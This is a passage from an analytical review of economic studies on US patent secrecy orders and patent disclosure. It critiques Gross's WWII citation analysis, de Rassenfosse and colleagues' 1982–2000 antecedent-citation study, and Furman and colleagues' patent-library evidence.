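There is no detectable effect across all owners, only among those without wartime research contracts. Their secret patents from 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than reviewed patents that stayed public, and those from 1945 were 6.4 points more likely. The difference is 12.9 points (95 per cent confidence interval about 4 to 22). Since 86 per cent of non-contractors' patents receive at least one citation, Gross describes this as an increase of nearly 15 per cent.

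The timing fits the approximate lengths of the secrecy orders. Applications from 1941 and 1942 were secret for about as long as those from 1940, and the estimates for them are small. The estimates are larger from 1943 onwards, when the orders became shorter. The fit is loose, though, because the estimate for 1944 is lower than the one for 1943 and could be due to chance.

Longer secrecy mostly affected whether a patent received any citations or very few. The probability of receiving at least two citations changed by 17.2 percentage points from 1940 to 1945, which is statistically significant. For four or more citations, the change is 11.8 points and could be due to chance, and the estimates for higher thresholds are too imprecise to be informative. Gross also estimated that secret patents from 1945 received about 1.65 times as many citations as those from 1940, relative to other patents of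 their year (his appendix table gives 1.77). That estimate does not adjust for patent class, so it is less reliable than the others.

Contractors show no effect, and the 17.8-point difference between the two groups in 1945 is statistically significant. Gross attributes this to contractors' ability to share their secret inventions. According to a 1942 OSRD memorandum, an owner could ask to show a secret invention to "reliable and responsible persons" if development or manufacture required it. In his first draft, Gross also quotes an official of the wartime petroleum agency who said that the orders "strictly interpreted would have hampered the petroleum industry", which implies that the industry did not interpret them strictly.

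This explanation is plausible but untested. Gross has no data on how many owners asked for permission, how many received it or whom they told. Contractors were also larger, and the government was paying many of them to work on related problems at the same time, so follow-on inventions might have appeared even if nobody had shared anything. Splitting the results by contract does not separate the effect of permission to share from the effects of these other advantages.

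The split is also a reason for some caution about the main result, because a researcher who divides a sample after finding nothing in the whole has more chances to find something by accident. Gross had good historical grounds for this division, and the groups differ by more than chance would easily produce, so the result is probably not an accident. But it applies to a minority of the secret patents, since contractors owned most of them.

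### Whether the later secret patents were simply better

The share of reviewed applications that reviewers made secret rose during the war, which suggests, if anything, that they became less selective. If they had become more selective, the secret patents of 1945 would have been more important than those of 1940, and that, rather than shorter secrecy, would explain their extra citations. Gross also found that secret patents did not become longer relative to others between 1940 and 1945, which matters because longer patents tend to receive more citations.

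A second check uses the patents that reviewers examined but left public. Any general rise or decline in military technology should affect these patents too. The last column of the table shows no such effect, with all five estimates within two points of zero and fairly precise.

A third check separates citations by the patent's own owner from citations by others. The owner always knew about the invention, so secrecy should reduce only other people's citations, whereas better inventions should attract more of both. Between the 1940 and 1945 filings, citations by others rose by a statistically significant 12.2 points, while citations by the owner rose by 5.0 points, which is not significant. Gross takes this as support for his interpretation, but the support is weak. The estimate for owners has a margin of error of about 15 points, so it is compatible with an increase as large as the one for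 others. Secrecy could also have reduced owners' citations, because the orders seem to have driven some owners out of their fields, and an owner who has left a field stops citing its own patents there.

The result also holds under a range of controls. Gross added the number of inventors, pages and drawings, the owner's patenting in the 1930s, and finally a separate term for every owner. The 1945 estimate stayed between 12.2 and 15.0 points. It rose slightly without the patents that agencies had released early and fell slightly without weapons patents.

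Traits that nobody recorded could still matter. Gross tested for this with a method by the economist Emily Oster, which uses how far an estimate moves when the recorded traits enter the equation to calculate how strong the unrecorded ones would have to be to reduce it to zero. For the 1945 estimate, they would have to be about three times as strong as the recorded traits. This result depends on a guess at how much of the variation a complete list of traits could explain. Gross followed Oster's suggestion of 1.3 times what the equation already explains. His equation explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether a patent receives a citation, so he assumed that even a complete list would explain less than 7 per cent. If an invention's real importance explains more than that, the check is too lenient.

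None of these checks deals fully with the changing mix of fields. In his first draft, Gross showed that secrecy orders shifted during the war from chemistry towards communications and electronics. The equation allows for a different average in each class and year, but it estimates only one secrecy gap per year across all classes. Secret patents may have outperformed ordinary ones by more in electronics than in chemistry, because radar research had many uses after the war. If so, the estimated gap would have shifted in favour of secret patents as more of them came from electronics, even if the length of secrecy made no difference. Estimating the gap separately for each field would help, although there may be too few secret patents from non-contractors to do it well.

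### New words in patent titles

The patent office began printing references on patents only in February 1947. Before then, examiners' citations of earlier patents stayed in the office's files, so the count omits every follow-on invention patented before that date. This affects patents filed in 1940 much more than those filed in 1945. Gross argues that it affects secret and public patents of the same year alike, but that is only roughly true. An ordinary patent filed in 1940 came out around 1942, and many of its first follow-on inventions would have received patents before 1947. A secret patent filed in 1940 came out around 1945 or 1946, so its first follow-on inventions are more likely to be in the record. The missing years may therefore hide some of the harm from secrecy, although the adjustment for grant year should correct part of this.

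One advantage of the late start is that the orders were over by 1947, so examiners could find the formerly secret patents and cite them. Examiners chose most citations in this period, by looking for earlier inventions that resembled the new one. A missing citation therefore probably means that nobody later patented anything close to the secret invention, rather than that someone copied it without acknowledgement.

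To avoid relying on citations alone, Gross took the word stems that first appeared in patent titles during the war and counted how many later patents, up to 1979, used each one in their titles. He had used such stems in the Du Pont test, but this time he drew them from every field. He found 1,143, nearly 100 of them from secret patents. "Radar" and "penicillin" are two of these. Titles are available for every year, so this measure does not depend on what the patent office printed in 1947.

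The main analysis covers the 561 stems from patents that non-contractors filed by the end of 1944. Among patents from 1940, stems from secret patents had about 63 per cent fewer later uses than stems from reviewed patents that stayed public, but among patents from 1944 they had more than twice as many. This change is significant, and stems from the public patents show no such change.

The word counts agree with the citations, but they rest on very few words. When the outcome is whether a stem reached a given number of uses, the estimates for 1940 are all exact multiples of one sixth (two thirds for ten uses, one third for twenty, one sixth for fifty). With the standard errors that Gross reports, this is consistent with a comparison using only six stems from reviewed patents, none of whose secret counterparts reached even ten uses. Every later year is measured against 1940, so one or two different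 words could have changed the overall result. The word counts suggest that the citation result is not purely a product of the 1947 rule, but they add little to what is known about the size of the effect.

### A lost generation of follow-on inventions

The orders lasted a few years, but the citations run to 1979. Gross considered two reasons why temporary secrecy might reduce them. Inventors may have forgotten the secret inventions for good and left whole lines of research unexplored, or the loss may have been limited to the inventions people would have made while the orders lasted.

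To find out, he looked at when the missing citations should have appeared. The table gives the change in the gap between the 1940 and 1945 filings, again for non-contractors, according to how many years after the original patent the citing patent was filed:

| Years after the original filing | Change in the gap, in points | Share of all patents with a citation from that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.8 | 9% |
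| 3 | 22.7* | 14% |
| 4 | 18.6* | 18% |
| 5 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 10 | 6.7 | 16% |
| 15 | 7.0 | 12% |
| 20 | −1.1 | 9% |
| 25 | 3.5 | 6% |

The difference is large after three and four years and then fades. An invention filed in 1940 was three years old in 1943, at the height of the secrecy programme, whereas one filed in early 1945 was three years old in 1948, more than two years after its secrecy order ended. Gross concludes that the country lost a generation of follow-on inventions but not its knowledge of the original ones.

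The table suggests that many follow-on inventions were never made, rather than made a few years late. If they had only been delayed, the long-secret patents should have received more citations than usual in later years, and the lower rows would be clearly negative, which they are not. But the estimate for ten years has a margin of error of almost 19 points in either direction, so the patents could still have caught up considerably.

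The 1947 rule is a bigger problem here than for the main result. A patent filed in 1943 was typically granted in 1946, before the office printed references. Most citations that a 1940 patent received after three years are therefore missing from the record, whether or not it was secret, and this shrinks any gap between the two groups towards zero. The record is complete for the patents of 1945. If secret patents had always had an advantage because they were more important, the missing citations could make that advantage seem to emerge only towards the end of the war. About two thirds of the 22.7 points come from the secret patents of 1945 doing unusually well, and the rest from those of 1940 doing badly.

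The reviewed patents that stayed public are evidence against this explanation. The same rule hid their early citations, yet their advantage over unreviewed patents is already visible in 1940, at 8 points after three years, and it does not grow. The lost generation is therefore probably real, but the estimate of 22.7 points may well be too high.

### Whether the orders kept the technology out of view

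Gross also tested whether the orders achieved their immediate purpose. He took the same new word stems, left out those that were already common before they appeared in a title, and followed their use from 1935 to 1955. He first searched the full text of patents that had never been secret, and then Google Books, Google's collection of scanned books, where he found 95 per cent of the stems.

In both collections, stems from secret patents were no more common than other new stems before 1945, relative to where each group had started. From 1945 they became more common, and they stayed that way until at least 1955. In Google Books the increase after the war was about 0.42 uses per million words, twice the average frequency of a stem in the sample. Stems from reviewed patents that stayed public show no such increase in books. (In patent texts Gross does report some effect for them, so part of the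 rise there may reflect the end of the war in general.)

The timing is good evidence that people wrote little about these technologies in public while the orders lasted. Words from secret patents described important inventions and later became popular, so they would probably have spread during the war without restrictions.

The government also classified its own research, so a word could be missing from books because of classification, a secrecy order or both, and the test cannot separate these causes. An engineer could also have described the principle of a secret device without using the term in its patent title, and the search would have missed that description.

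The test cannot detect what foreign intelligence services learned. A spy who copied a drawing in a factory would leave no trace in Google Books, and a foreign laboratory that made the same invention independently would leave none in American patents. Even if no rival had learned anything, showing that this mattered would require further evidence, for example that Germany or Japan could have built the device and used it in time. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulated Gross's study as a working paper, goes too far when it writes in its one-line summary that the policy "kept inventions out of enemy hands". The study measures the harm secrecy caused and whether the public could read about the inventions. It does not estimate the harm secrecy prevented, so it cannot show whether the benefits of the orders outweighed the harm.

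### The effect on whole fields

Adding up the missing citations does not give the total loss to radar or chemistry, because the comparison is between secret patents and public ones in the same class. Suppose engineers who could not learn of a secret antenna improved a public one instead. The secret patent would lose a citation and the public one would gain it, so the gap between them would grow by two although the field had lost nothing. The gap can also understate the loss, because if secrecy slowed down everybody in the field, secret and public patents would both lose citations.

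The rapid growth of the most affected patent classes does not show how secrecy affected later research either. They might have grown as fast or faster without it, and the classes with no secrecy orders are a poor guide to how radar or synthetic rubber would have developed. The government was also winding down its wartime research in the years after the war, which could explain the dip in that period.

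Of the 6,353 secret patents that Gross could trace, non-contractors owned at most 40 per cent, or about 2,500. If long secrecy had lowered the chance of a citation by 13 percentage points for all of them, about 330 patents that would otherwise have had at least one follow-on invention would have had none. This is a rough upper limit, and the real number is probably lower because many of these orders were short. The estimate excludes patents that lost only some of their citations, and the effects on people who would have built on the missing follow-on inventions.

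### What changed between the drafts and the published paper

The first draft, from February 2019, made stronger claims about follow-on invention. Gross wrote that secrecy had reduced *and delayed* such invention, and had reduced entry into patenting. His evidence for the delay was that secret patents filed in 1945 reached half of their eventual citations two years sooner than those filed in 1940, and that new words from secret patents took more than twenty years to catch up with other new words. He based the claim about entry on the most affected patent classes, where the share of patents from first-time owners fell by nearly 10 per cent after the war and took almost a decade to recover.

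The May 2019 revision of *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Gross, 2019) no longer includes the claims of delay and reduced entry in its abstract or introduction. The only claims in the abstract are that secrecy reduced follow-on invention and restricted commercialisation. The published paper does not restore the older claims, but it adds the results on firms and the analysis behind the lost generation.

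At least one of the dropped findings was hard to interpret, because a patent granted two and a half years late will tend to be cited late even if secrecy changed nobody's research. The finding on entry had a better basis, since Gross saw no decline before the war, but the end of the war changed these fields in many ways at once. Neither finding should be considered established.

The main citation result varies less between versions. The difference between the 1945 and 1940 filings is about 15 per cent for non-contractors in all three, although the published paper uses a stricter equation that also adjusts for grant year.

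Gross also changed the claim about effectiveness. In May 2019 he credited the secrecy orders with keeping technology out of view "as part of the security policies in place during the war", which describes the evidence better than the published abstract does. In that abstract he drops the phrase and credits compulsory secrecy alone, though he still mentions the other security measures in the paper itself.

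## Secrecy orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000

Gross could only compare longer secrecy with shorter secrecy. More recent orders allow secrecy to be compared with openness, because agencies impose and lift them one at a time while similar inventions are published as usual. De Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri (2024) made this comparison in *Do patents enable disclosure?*, using 2,542 patents that had once been under a secrecy order. They estimate that orders lasting more than three years reduced follow-on inventions by about 40 per cent, and that the loss continued after the orders ended.

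### Counting citations to older patents

Nobody can cite a patent while it is secret, so citations to it can't be used to measure later research during that period. The study therefore counts citations to its antecedent patents, the older public patents that it cites. This is possible because examiners search for earlier inventions even when an application is under a secrecy order, and the list of references becomes public with the patent.

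Suppose two antenna patents from 1978 each have three citations by 1986. That year, engineers file an improvement on each patent that cites it. The patent office keeps the first improvement secret until 1991, while the second stays public. Over the next five years, the first patent receives two more citations and the second receives four. If both patents were equally promising in 1986, the secrecy order prevented two follow-on inventions.

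The method assumes that inventions build on earlier ones. An engineer who learns of an improvement to a patented antenna may improve it further, and the resulting patent will often cite the original antenna patent too. If a secrecy order prevents anyone from learning of the improvement, that line of work stops and the original patent doesn't receive those later citations.

The study's percentages measure the fall in all citations to an antecedent, including citations from people who would never have used the secret invention. They therefore do not measure the share of the secret invention's own follow-on inventions that secrecy prevented. If half of an antecedent's citations normally came through the newer patent, a 36 per cent fall in the total would mean that secrecy had prevented 72 per cent of that half.

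### Two rounds of matching

The sample excludes 421 patents with foreign owners, which leaves 2,121. Each candidate control patent had the same main class and filing year as a patent in the sample, and its examiner had also handled at least one secret patent.

They then collected the antecedents of both groups and matched them across the groups. An affected antecedent and its control had to have the same class, filing year, owner location (the United States or abroad) and number of citations up to the year of the secrecy order.

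| Step | Secret patents or their antecedents | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Patents with US owners, and candidate controls | 2,121 | 123,618 |
| Patents matched on class and filing year | 1,941 | 46,291 |
| Antecedents of these patents | 16,146 | 410,377 |
| Antecedents after the second round | 1,313 | 3,176 |
| Antecedents in the final sample | 505 | 1,244 |

The last step removed secrecy orders of three years or less, because short orders often delayed publication very little. Until November 2000, the office published patents only when it granted them, which typically took about 23 months. It then began to publish applications after 18 months, so the sample ends with filings from 2000. The 505 affected antecedents belong to 297 secret patents, and the 1,244 controls belong to 1,152 ordinary patents.

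The final sample covers about one in eight of the secret patents identified. It probably over-represents antecedents with few citations, because a counterpart with the same number of citations in the same class and year is easier to find for a patent with two or three citations than for one with thirty. The antecedents in the final sample averaged 2.8 citations before the order, so the results may not apply to inventions on which a whole field depends.

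After the second round, 725 secret patents remained, including those with short orders. The largest classes were miscellaneous materials (52 patents), radar (50), ammunition and explosives (33) and acoustic wave systems (31). Eighteen were in computers and data processing.

The authors then estimated this equation:

Yᵢ = c + φ · Secretᵢ + γ · Xᵢ + δ(class) + δ(filing years) + εᵢ

Y is the number of citations that antecedent *i* received from the year of the secrecy order onwards, excluding citations from its own owner and from foreign patents. Secret is 1 if a secret patent cites the antecedent and 0 if the antecedent is a control, so φ is the difference in citations between the two groups. X is a set of traits such as the number of inventors, claims, references and earlier citations. The δ terms remove differences between classes and between filing years, for both the antecedent and the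 patent that cites it.

### How many citations went missing

While the orders lasted, affected antecedents received 1.35 fewer citations than their controls (95 per cent confidence interval about 0.9 to 1.8). The gap had grown to 2.48 citations five years after the secret patent came out.

The reported fall of 41 per cent is the first figure, 1.35, divided by 3.31, the average for the whole sample. But that average includes the affected antecedents, which had already lost citations. The controls are the better baseline because they show what would have happened without secrecy. They averaged 3.72, so the fall is 36 per cent (1.35 ÷ 3.72). Using the controls also reduces the five-year figure from 45 per cent (2.48 ÷ 5.48) to 40 per cent (2.48 ÷ 6.23).

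A few patents receive far more citations than the rest, which can distort an ordinary regression. Repeating the estimate with a negative binomial model, which is designed for counts, gives falls of 29 per cent during secrecy and 33 per cent by five years after release, again relative to the whole sample. These figures may be too low. The model estimates a percentage change, and the number of citations this implies depends on the kind of patent used in the calculation. The raw averages of the two groups, which are well matched on the recorded traits, differ by 37 and 41 per cent.

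The authors also conclude that longer orders do more harm, because the gap during secrecy rises to 1.77 citations for orders of at least six years. But those antecedents also had more time to gather citations. In percentage terms, the fall is 43 per cent instead of 41, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### After the orders ended

The study reports running totals. Subtracting each from the next gives the citations that an average antecedent received in each period:

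| Period | Affected antecedents | Controls | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 2.81 | 2.81 | none |
| During secrecy | 2.33 | 3.72 | 37% |
| First three years after release | 0.88 | 1.56 | 44% |
| Fourth and fifth years after release | 0.46 | 0.95 | 52% |

The percentage shortfall did not shrink after release, and may have grown. The authors, like Gross, describe the missing inventions as a lost generation. Nobody can build on an improvement that was never made, so the loss can continue after the original secret is out. In EPFL's summary of the work, *New study on the impact of patent disclosure on follow-on inventions* (2024), de Rassenfosse says that knowledge creation "has taken a different path".

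The field may have lost less than the table suggests if inventors took another path. As in Gross's comparison, inventors who built on a control patent instead of a secret one would widen the gap without any loss to the field. Inventors did cite the secret patents once they were public. The 725 matched ones received an average of 16.6 citations, although the study gives no comparable figure for their controls.

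The lack of any recovery is somewhat surprising, because people could read the secret patents after release. Five years may be too short for a recovery to appear, since a new invention takes time to develop and patent. In Gross's wartime data, the gap was largest three to four years after the original filing and then faded. A gap that never narrows could also mean that the affected antecedents had worse prospects from the start.

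### Fewer inventions, patents or citations

The study repeated the estimate in several ways. The percentages below are relative to each sample's average, as in the study, and an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level.

| What the authors counted | During secrecy | By five years after release |
|---|---|---|
| All citations (main result) | −1.35* (−41%) | −2.48* (−45%) |
| All citations, stricter matching | −1.59* (−50%) | −2.80* (−55%) |
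| All citations, orders shorter than a year | −0.17 (−18%) | 0.24 (+6%) |
| Patents with similar text | −0.82* (−24%) | −2.25* (−28%) |
| Patents with very similar text | −0.50* (−53%) | −1.12* (−52%) |
| Citations by defence contractors | −0.60* (−27%) | −1.15* (−34%) |
| Citations by others | −0.90* (−72%) | −1.51* (−65%) |
| Citations from fields with secrecy orders | −1.12* (−42%) | −1.94* (−46%) |
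| Citations from fields without secrecy orders | −0.24* (−38%) | −0.55* (−47%) |

Examiners and inventors who find a public patent will look up the older patents it cites and may cite them too. The controls could therefore have gained citations without anybody making more inventions.

The text comparison is a good test of whether the loss is in inventions or only in references. A Google model converts the text of each patent into a list of numbers, so that patents with similar content have similar lists. The comparison starts with the hundred patents most similar to each antecedent, keeps the US ones in the same class as the newer patent that cites the antecedent, and counts how many appeared during and after the order. Fewer similar patents appeared around the affected antecedents, and the fall was steeper for those with a similarity score above 0.85 than for the broader group above 0.80.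 At least part of the loss therefore seems to be in inventions.

The text evidence for a continuing loss is less stable, because it depends on how similar patents are counted. In their 2020 draft, *Do Patents Enable Disclosure?*, de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri counted only the fifty most similar patents and set no minimum similarity score. The shortfall was 0.69 patents during secrecy and 0.84 by five years after release, so most of it arose while the orders were in force. With the published measure, the shortfall almost triples after release.

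Inventors may also have kept working but stopped applying for patents, for fear of receiving a secrecy order. If so, citations by defence contractors should have fallen most, because contractors knew most about the orders and had the most reason to fear them. Instead, citations by others fell much more steeply. The paper takes this as evidence that people actually invented less.

Contractors may have lost less because they had other ways to hear about secret work. That would fit Gross's finding that contractors' secret patents did not lose citations. But the contractors in his study owned the secret patents, whereas the contractors here made the later inventions, so neither result directly confirms the other.

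The last two rows test the same worry by separating out patent classes that had no secret patents in the period, where inventors had little reason to avoid the patent office. Citations from those classes fell by a similar percentage. These citations make up only about a fifth of the total, so the estimate is imprecise. Some of these classes may also appear free of secrecy orders only because their secret patents are still secret.

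A secrecy order can also reduce later invention by driving its recipient out of the field, as Gross found for small firms. To see how much of the loss came from recipients, de Rassenfosse and colleagues removed all citations from owners that had ever received an order. The remaining citations still fell by 41 per cent during secrecy, which suggests that most of the loss came from other people, who could not learn of the invention.

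### Inventors near and far

If documents help people to learn about inventions, they should matter most to those who live too far away to hear the news in person. The authors therefore split the citations by the distance between the owner of the citing patent and the owner of the antecedent, using 1,033 antecedents with US owners:

| Distance | Change in citations during secrecy | Relative to the average |
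|---|---|---|
| Under 100 km | −0.12 | −21% |
| Under 500 km | −0.21 | −17% |
| 500 to 1,000 km | −0.47* | −68% |
| Over 1,000 km | −0.77* | −33% |

Secrecy orders had no detectable effect on later research within 500 km, but a clear effect beyond that distance. The paper concludes that nearby inventors shared much of the same knowledge anyway, while distant ones depended more on the patent document.

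The contrast between nearby and distant owners is weaker than it looks. The estimate for owners within 500 km is compatible with anything from a fall of 53 per cent to a rise of 18 per cent, so a fall of about a third at every distance is hard to rule out. The effect also doesn't grow steadily with distance. In percentage terms, it is twice as large between 500 and 1,000 km as it is beyond 1,000 km.

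The study also measures distance from the wrong place for this question. It uses a firm's distance from the owner of an antecedent, but a firm near that owner may be across the country from the person who made the secret invention. The distance to that person is the one that matters for hearing about the secret.

Even a clear difference would not show that people learned from the patent document itself. A secrecy order also stops journal articles and conference talks, which reach distant inventors too. Legal scholars call these *peripheral* disclosures, which are safer for inventors to make when they have a patent. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these disclosures from that of the document. The distance result therefore favours some form of long-distance communication as the explanation, but does not show that it was patents.

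### Whether the antecedents had equal prospects

Two antecedents with the same number of citations in 1988 can be cited at very different rates afterward. Within the radar class, for example, a secret patent on a missile seeker might cite an older patent on tracking targets, while its control might cite one on measuring rainfall. If military research shrank while weather services kept buying radars, the target-tracking patent would gain fewer citations than the rainfall patent even without a secrecy order.

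This is a real possibility in these data because most of the secret patents date from the late 1980s and early 1990s, so many of the longer orders ran through the end of the Cold War. The paper reports no significant difference between orders imposed during the Cold War and those imposed afterwards, but it does not give the numbers. That comparison would also count a six-year order from 1988 as a Cold War order, although it was in force mostly afterwards.

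In the 2020 draft, affected antecedents received more citations from US government agencies during secrecy than their controls did, roughly 0.18 against 0.11, which is a sign that the two groups did differ. De Rassenfosse and colleagues wrote in that draft that this was because agencies could still read the secret applications. But government laboratories do a lot of military research, and they would cite the antecedents of military inventions more often even if they never saw the secret applications. The published paper omits this test.

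The best evidence that the groups were similar comes from orders shorter than a year. These barely delayed publication, so any gap would come from the antecedents themselves. The estimate during secrecy is too imprecise to help, since it is compatible with a fall of almost half, but the five-year estimate makes a fall of more than about 21 per cent unlikely. However, an agency that lifts an order within months probably regards the invention as less sensitive than one it keeps secret for six years, so the antecedents of the long-secret inventions may still have been more military.

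Stricter matching also supports the finding. The control patent had to share at least one reference with the secret patent, which makes it more likely that the two covered the same subject. If poor matches had produced the gap, better ones should have narrowed it, but it widened to 50 per cent. The paper reports similar results from matching on the wider network of citations, again without figures.

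The draft called it "clearly exogenous" whether a secret patent cites an antecedent, meaning that this is unrelated to the antecedent's own traits. The published paper drops this claim and treats the question as one to test, which is more reasonable. Differences in the antecedents' prospects could explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it.

### Whether the citing patents are in the count

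Every antecedent in the study has at least one citation, because the authors found it through a newer patent that cites it. If the count includes this citation for controls but not for affected antecedents, the controls get one extra citation each, which would be most of the gap of 1.35.

The authors do not say how they treat these citations, but the 2020 draft suggests that the secret patents, at least, are mostly absent from the count during secrecy. Removing all citations from owners with secrecy orders, which should include those from the secret patents themselves, lowered the sample average only from 3.31 to 3.13. Affected antecedents make up 29 per cent of the sample, so if each one's count had included its secret patent, removing the secret patents alone should have lowered the average by nearly 0.29.

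It is harder to tell whether the controls' citing patents are absent too. If the authors date a citation by the newer patent's filing date, there is no problem, because each secret patent and its control were filed in the same year and would fall inside or outside the period together. If they use its grant date, the control's citation would usually fall within the secrecy period, while the secret patent's would fall only at the very end, where the count may stop. In the worst case, removing one citation from each control would leave a gap of 0.35 on an average of 2.72, a fall of 13 per cent instead of 36.

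The test with short orders cannot settle this. The office granted those secret patents at about the same time as their controls, so the problem would hardly arise in that test.

In another, more informative test from the draft, De Rassenfosse and colleagues split the citations by whether they came from the same class as the newer patent. During secrecy, the shortfall was 1.11 citations within that class and 0.24 in all other classes. They expected this pattern, because people in the same field had most use for the secret invention. But an extra citation for each control would produce almost the same pattern, since it would always come from that class. The estimate for the other classes, a fall of 16 per cent, avoids this problem but could be due to chance.

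Two other results also avoid this problem. The controls' citing patents all belong to classes with secrecy orders, so they cannot have caused the 38 per cent fall in classes without such orders. Almost all of these patents would also have come out while the orders were still in force, so they cannot explain why the gap grew by another 1.13 citations after release. Some loss therefore seems likely even in the worst case, but the figure of 40 per cent during secrecy should be treated with caution until someone clarifies the count.

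### The 2020 draft and later work

The main estimates are the same in the draft and the published paper. The fall described in the summary is 30 to 50 per cent in the draft and 40 per cent in the published paper.

The table of group averages changed more between the draft and the published version. In the draft, controls averaged 2.35 citations during secrecy and affected antecedents averaged 1.56. These figures imply an overall average of about 2.1, but the average in the draft's regressions is 3.31, so the figures cannot describe the final sample. They may come from the larger sample that includes short orders. The published averages fit the regressions, so the error does not seem to affect the results.

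The published paper also concludes that the Invention Secrecy Act achieves its purpose by making sensitive technology less visible. The evidence for this is thin, because the Act is aimed at foreign rivals and the paper's count excludes foreign patents.

No independent team seems to have replicated or formally criticised the study by de Rassenfosse and colleagues. In April 2026, IDEAS, a database of economics papers, listed nine works that cite it, and none of their titles suggests a replication or critique.

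The other, Trlifaj (2025), in *Government Transparency and Innovation*, cites the study as finding a decrease similar to Gross's. Both are decreases, but their sizes are not comparable because Gross's main result concerns whether secret patents received any citations, while the later study counts citations to older patents.

Trlifaj also notes that studies of patent disclosure cover only inventions that someone eventually patents, a minority of all inventions. De Rassenfosse and colleagues add that their results may not apply to secrecy that firms choose. A firm that keeps a trade secret can still sell the product or tell a partner about it.

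## Cases in which access to knowledge changed but patent rights did not

A secrecy order takes away both the patent and public access to the information. Citations fell by an estimated 41 per cent under the orders on patents filed between 1982 and 2000, but it is hard to tell which loss caused the fall. Economists who study ordinary patents have the same difficulty, because inventors get the exclusive right in exchange for publishing the invention, as a column on the economics website VoxEU explains.

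To separate the two causes, researchers need events that changed access to knowledge but not patent rights. Three come close: the US patent office opened dozens of patent libraries between 1975 and 1997, a law made it publish most applications earlier from November 2000, and the First World War cut scientists off from colleagues on the other side.

### Whether inventors learn from patents

Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, name Roin and Lemley among the legal scholars who doubt that inventors learn much from patents. These scholars argue that patent attorneys write vaguely and that engineers have a legal reason not to read patents. If a company infringes a patent it knew about, the infringement may be wilful, and a US court can then triple the damages.

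If these scholars are right, withholding a patent document barely hinders later inventors. The harm from secrecy orders would then have to come from the loss of patent rights or from the ban on articles, talks and conversations about the invention.

Inventors report that reading patents saves them time, but how much depends on the field. In a survey by Harhoff, cited by Furman and colleagues, the average inventor reported saving 25 hours in chemistry, 8 in process engineering, 5 in mechanical engineering and 3 in electrical engineering. A chemical patent shows the structure of the molecule, which leaves an attorney little room to be vague.

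Pfizer's antibiotic Zithromax is an example from chemistry. The company had tested more than 2,000 compounds since 1974 and was about to give up in 1980, when its chemists found a patent by the Yugoslav firm Pliva on a molecule with the properties they wanted. Pfizer applied for a patent on a modified version only six months after Pliva's patent came out. It later took a licence from Pliva, and annual sales of Zithromax peaked at $2 billion.

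Surveys of patent library users also found that most were inventors or entrepreneurs, and fewer than 16 per cent were attorneys, patent agents or other legal staff. But these people had chosen to visit a patent library, so we can't tell from the surveys how many inventors never read patents. Surveys and anecdotes can't show whether reading patents leads to more inventions overall.

### Patent libraries, 1975 to 1997

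Before the internet, an inventor who wanted to search and read complete patents had to visit the patent office near Washington or a library with its own patent collection. There were 20 such libraries in 1975, mostly in the industrial Midwest and on the East Coast. The patent office then set out to have at least one in every state and achieved this in 1997. Each new patent library was an existing library that acquired the patents of the previous 20 years, trained staff to help with searches and gave the public free access. Patent rights were the same across the country, whether or not a city had a patent library.

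Furman and colleagues compared the areas within 15 miles of 45 new patent libraries with the areas around 267 control libraries in the same states. All of them were federal depository libraries, which keep laws and other government documents for the public. The equation is:

Patentsⱼₜ / Populationⱼ = β₁ · Postₜ + β₂ · PatLibⱼ · Postₜ + αⱼ + γₜ + εⱼₜ

Here *j* is the area around one library and *t* is a year, from five years before the opening to five years after. Post is 1 in the years after the opening for both the new patent library and its controls, and PatLib is 1 only for the patent library. α and γ remove constant differences between areas and changes that affected all areas in a given year. β₂ is therefore the additional change in patenting around the new patent libraries.

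The estimated effect is 3.2 more patents a year per 100,000 people, 18 per cent above the average of 17.8. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.3 to 6.1 patents, so the true effect could be close to zero or as large as a third of the average. Estimates using other control groups range from 8 to 20 per cent. The additional patents do not seem to have been trivial, since average citations per patent did not fall.

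The main objection is that libraries had to apply, and a librarian might have applied because local firms were expanding, in which case patenting would have increased anyway. Furman and colleagues reply that the librarian would have had to predict the year of the increase, because patenting around the new libraries followed the same path as elsewhere until they opened. Some librarians also gave reasons for applying that had little to do with local industry, such as the annual training in Washington. Honolulu and Big Rapids, Michigan, had patent libraries before San Francisco and New Haven did.

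The strictest test uses only cities that received a patent library at some point and compares those that already had one with those still waiting. The increase is then 13 per cent and still statistically significant. Permanent differences between cities that wanted a library and those that did not therefore cannot explain this increase, but a city could still have applied just as its industry was starting to grow quickly.

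To find out whether the information in the patents caused the increase, Furman and colleagues looked at the fields and the wording of the new patents. The increase was largest in chemistry, where patents are most informative. For the wording, they sorted patents by whether the words in them had appeared in earlier patents from the same area or elsewhere in the country (an asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 per cent level):

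| Patents per 100,000 people | Average | Change after opening |
|---|---|---|
| All patents with usable text | 18.3 | 3.4* |
| With a word new to the area but already used elsewhere | 6.5 | 1.9* |
| With a word that reached the area only after the opening | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| With a word new to all US patents | 1.7 | −0.2 |
| With only words already used in the area | 9.5 | 0.8 |

More than half of the increase came from patents with words that inventors elsewhere had already used, as one would expect if local inventors were reading about distant work. Patents with only familiar words show no clear increase, although they should have increased too if the libraries had mainly taught people how the patent system works. The estimate for these patents is too imprecise to rule out an increase of 25 per cent.

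New arrivals could produce the same pattern of words. If a chemical company from New Jersey opened a laboratory in Raleigh, its patents would contain words that were new to Raleigh but not to the country. This explanation is plausible because Andrews (2020), whom Furman and colleagues cite, found that new universities increased local patenting by 45 per cent, mainly through population growth and apparently not through the spread of knowledge. But the patent libraries were not new institutions, and the result does not depend on any one library. The number of local patent attorneys also did not change, although a general boom might have changed it.

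The best evidence against a local boom is in the working paper *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation* (Furman, Nagler and Watzinger, 2018), which reports that the libraries' effect disappeared once the internet arrived. By then people no longer needed a library to read patents, but there is no reason to expect that a boom caused by new firms would have ended at that point.

The legal scholars therefore seem wrong about chemistry but may be largely right about other fields. Furman and colleagues say their results offer "qualified support" for the critics.

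### Publication after eighteen months

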